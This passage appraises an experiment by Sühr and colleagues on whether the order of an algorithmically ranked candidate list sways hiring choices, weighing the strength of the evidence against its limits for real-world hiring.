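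The random assignment makes this good evidence that order affects choices in the experiment. It is weaker evidence about real hiring, because nobody got a job and participants earned less than a dollar each. Sühr and colleagues also picked lists in which most of the women ranked in the bottom half, which left plenty of room for improvement. They told participants that an algorithm had ranked the candidates partly by how likely they were to do the job well, which may have made people trust the order more. But all ten candidates fitted on one screen. In a real search with hundreds of results, a low position could do more harm, because many employers would never scroll far enough to see the candidate.
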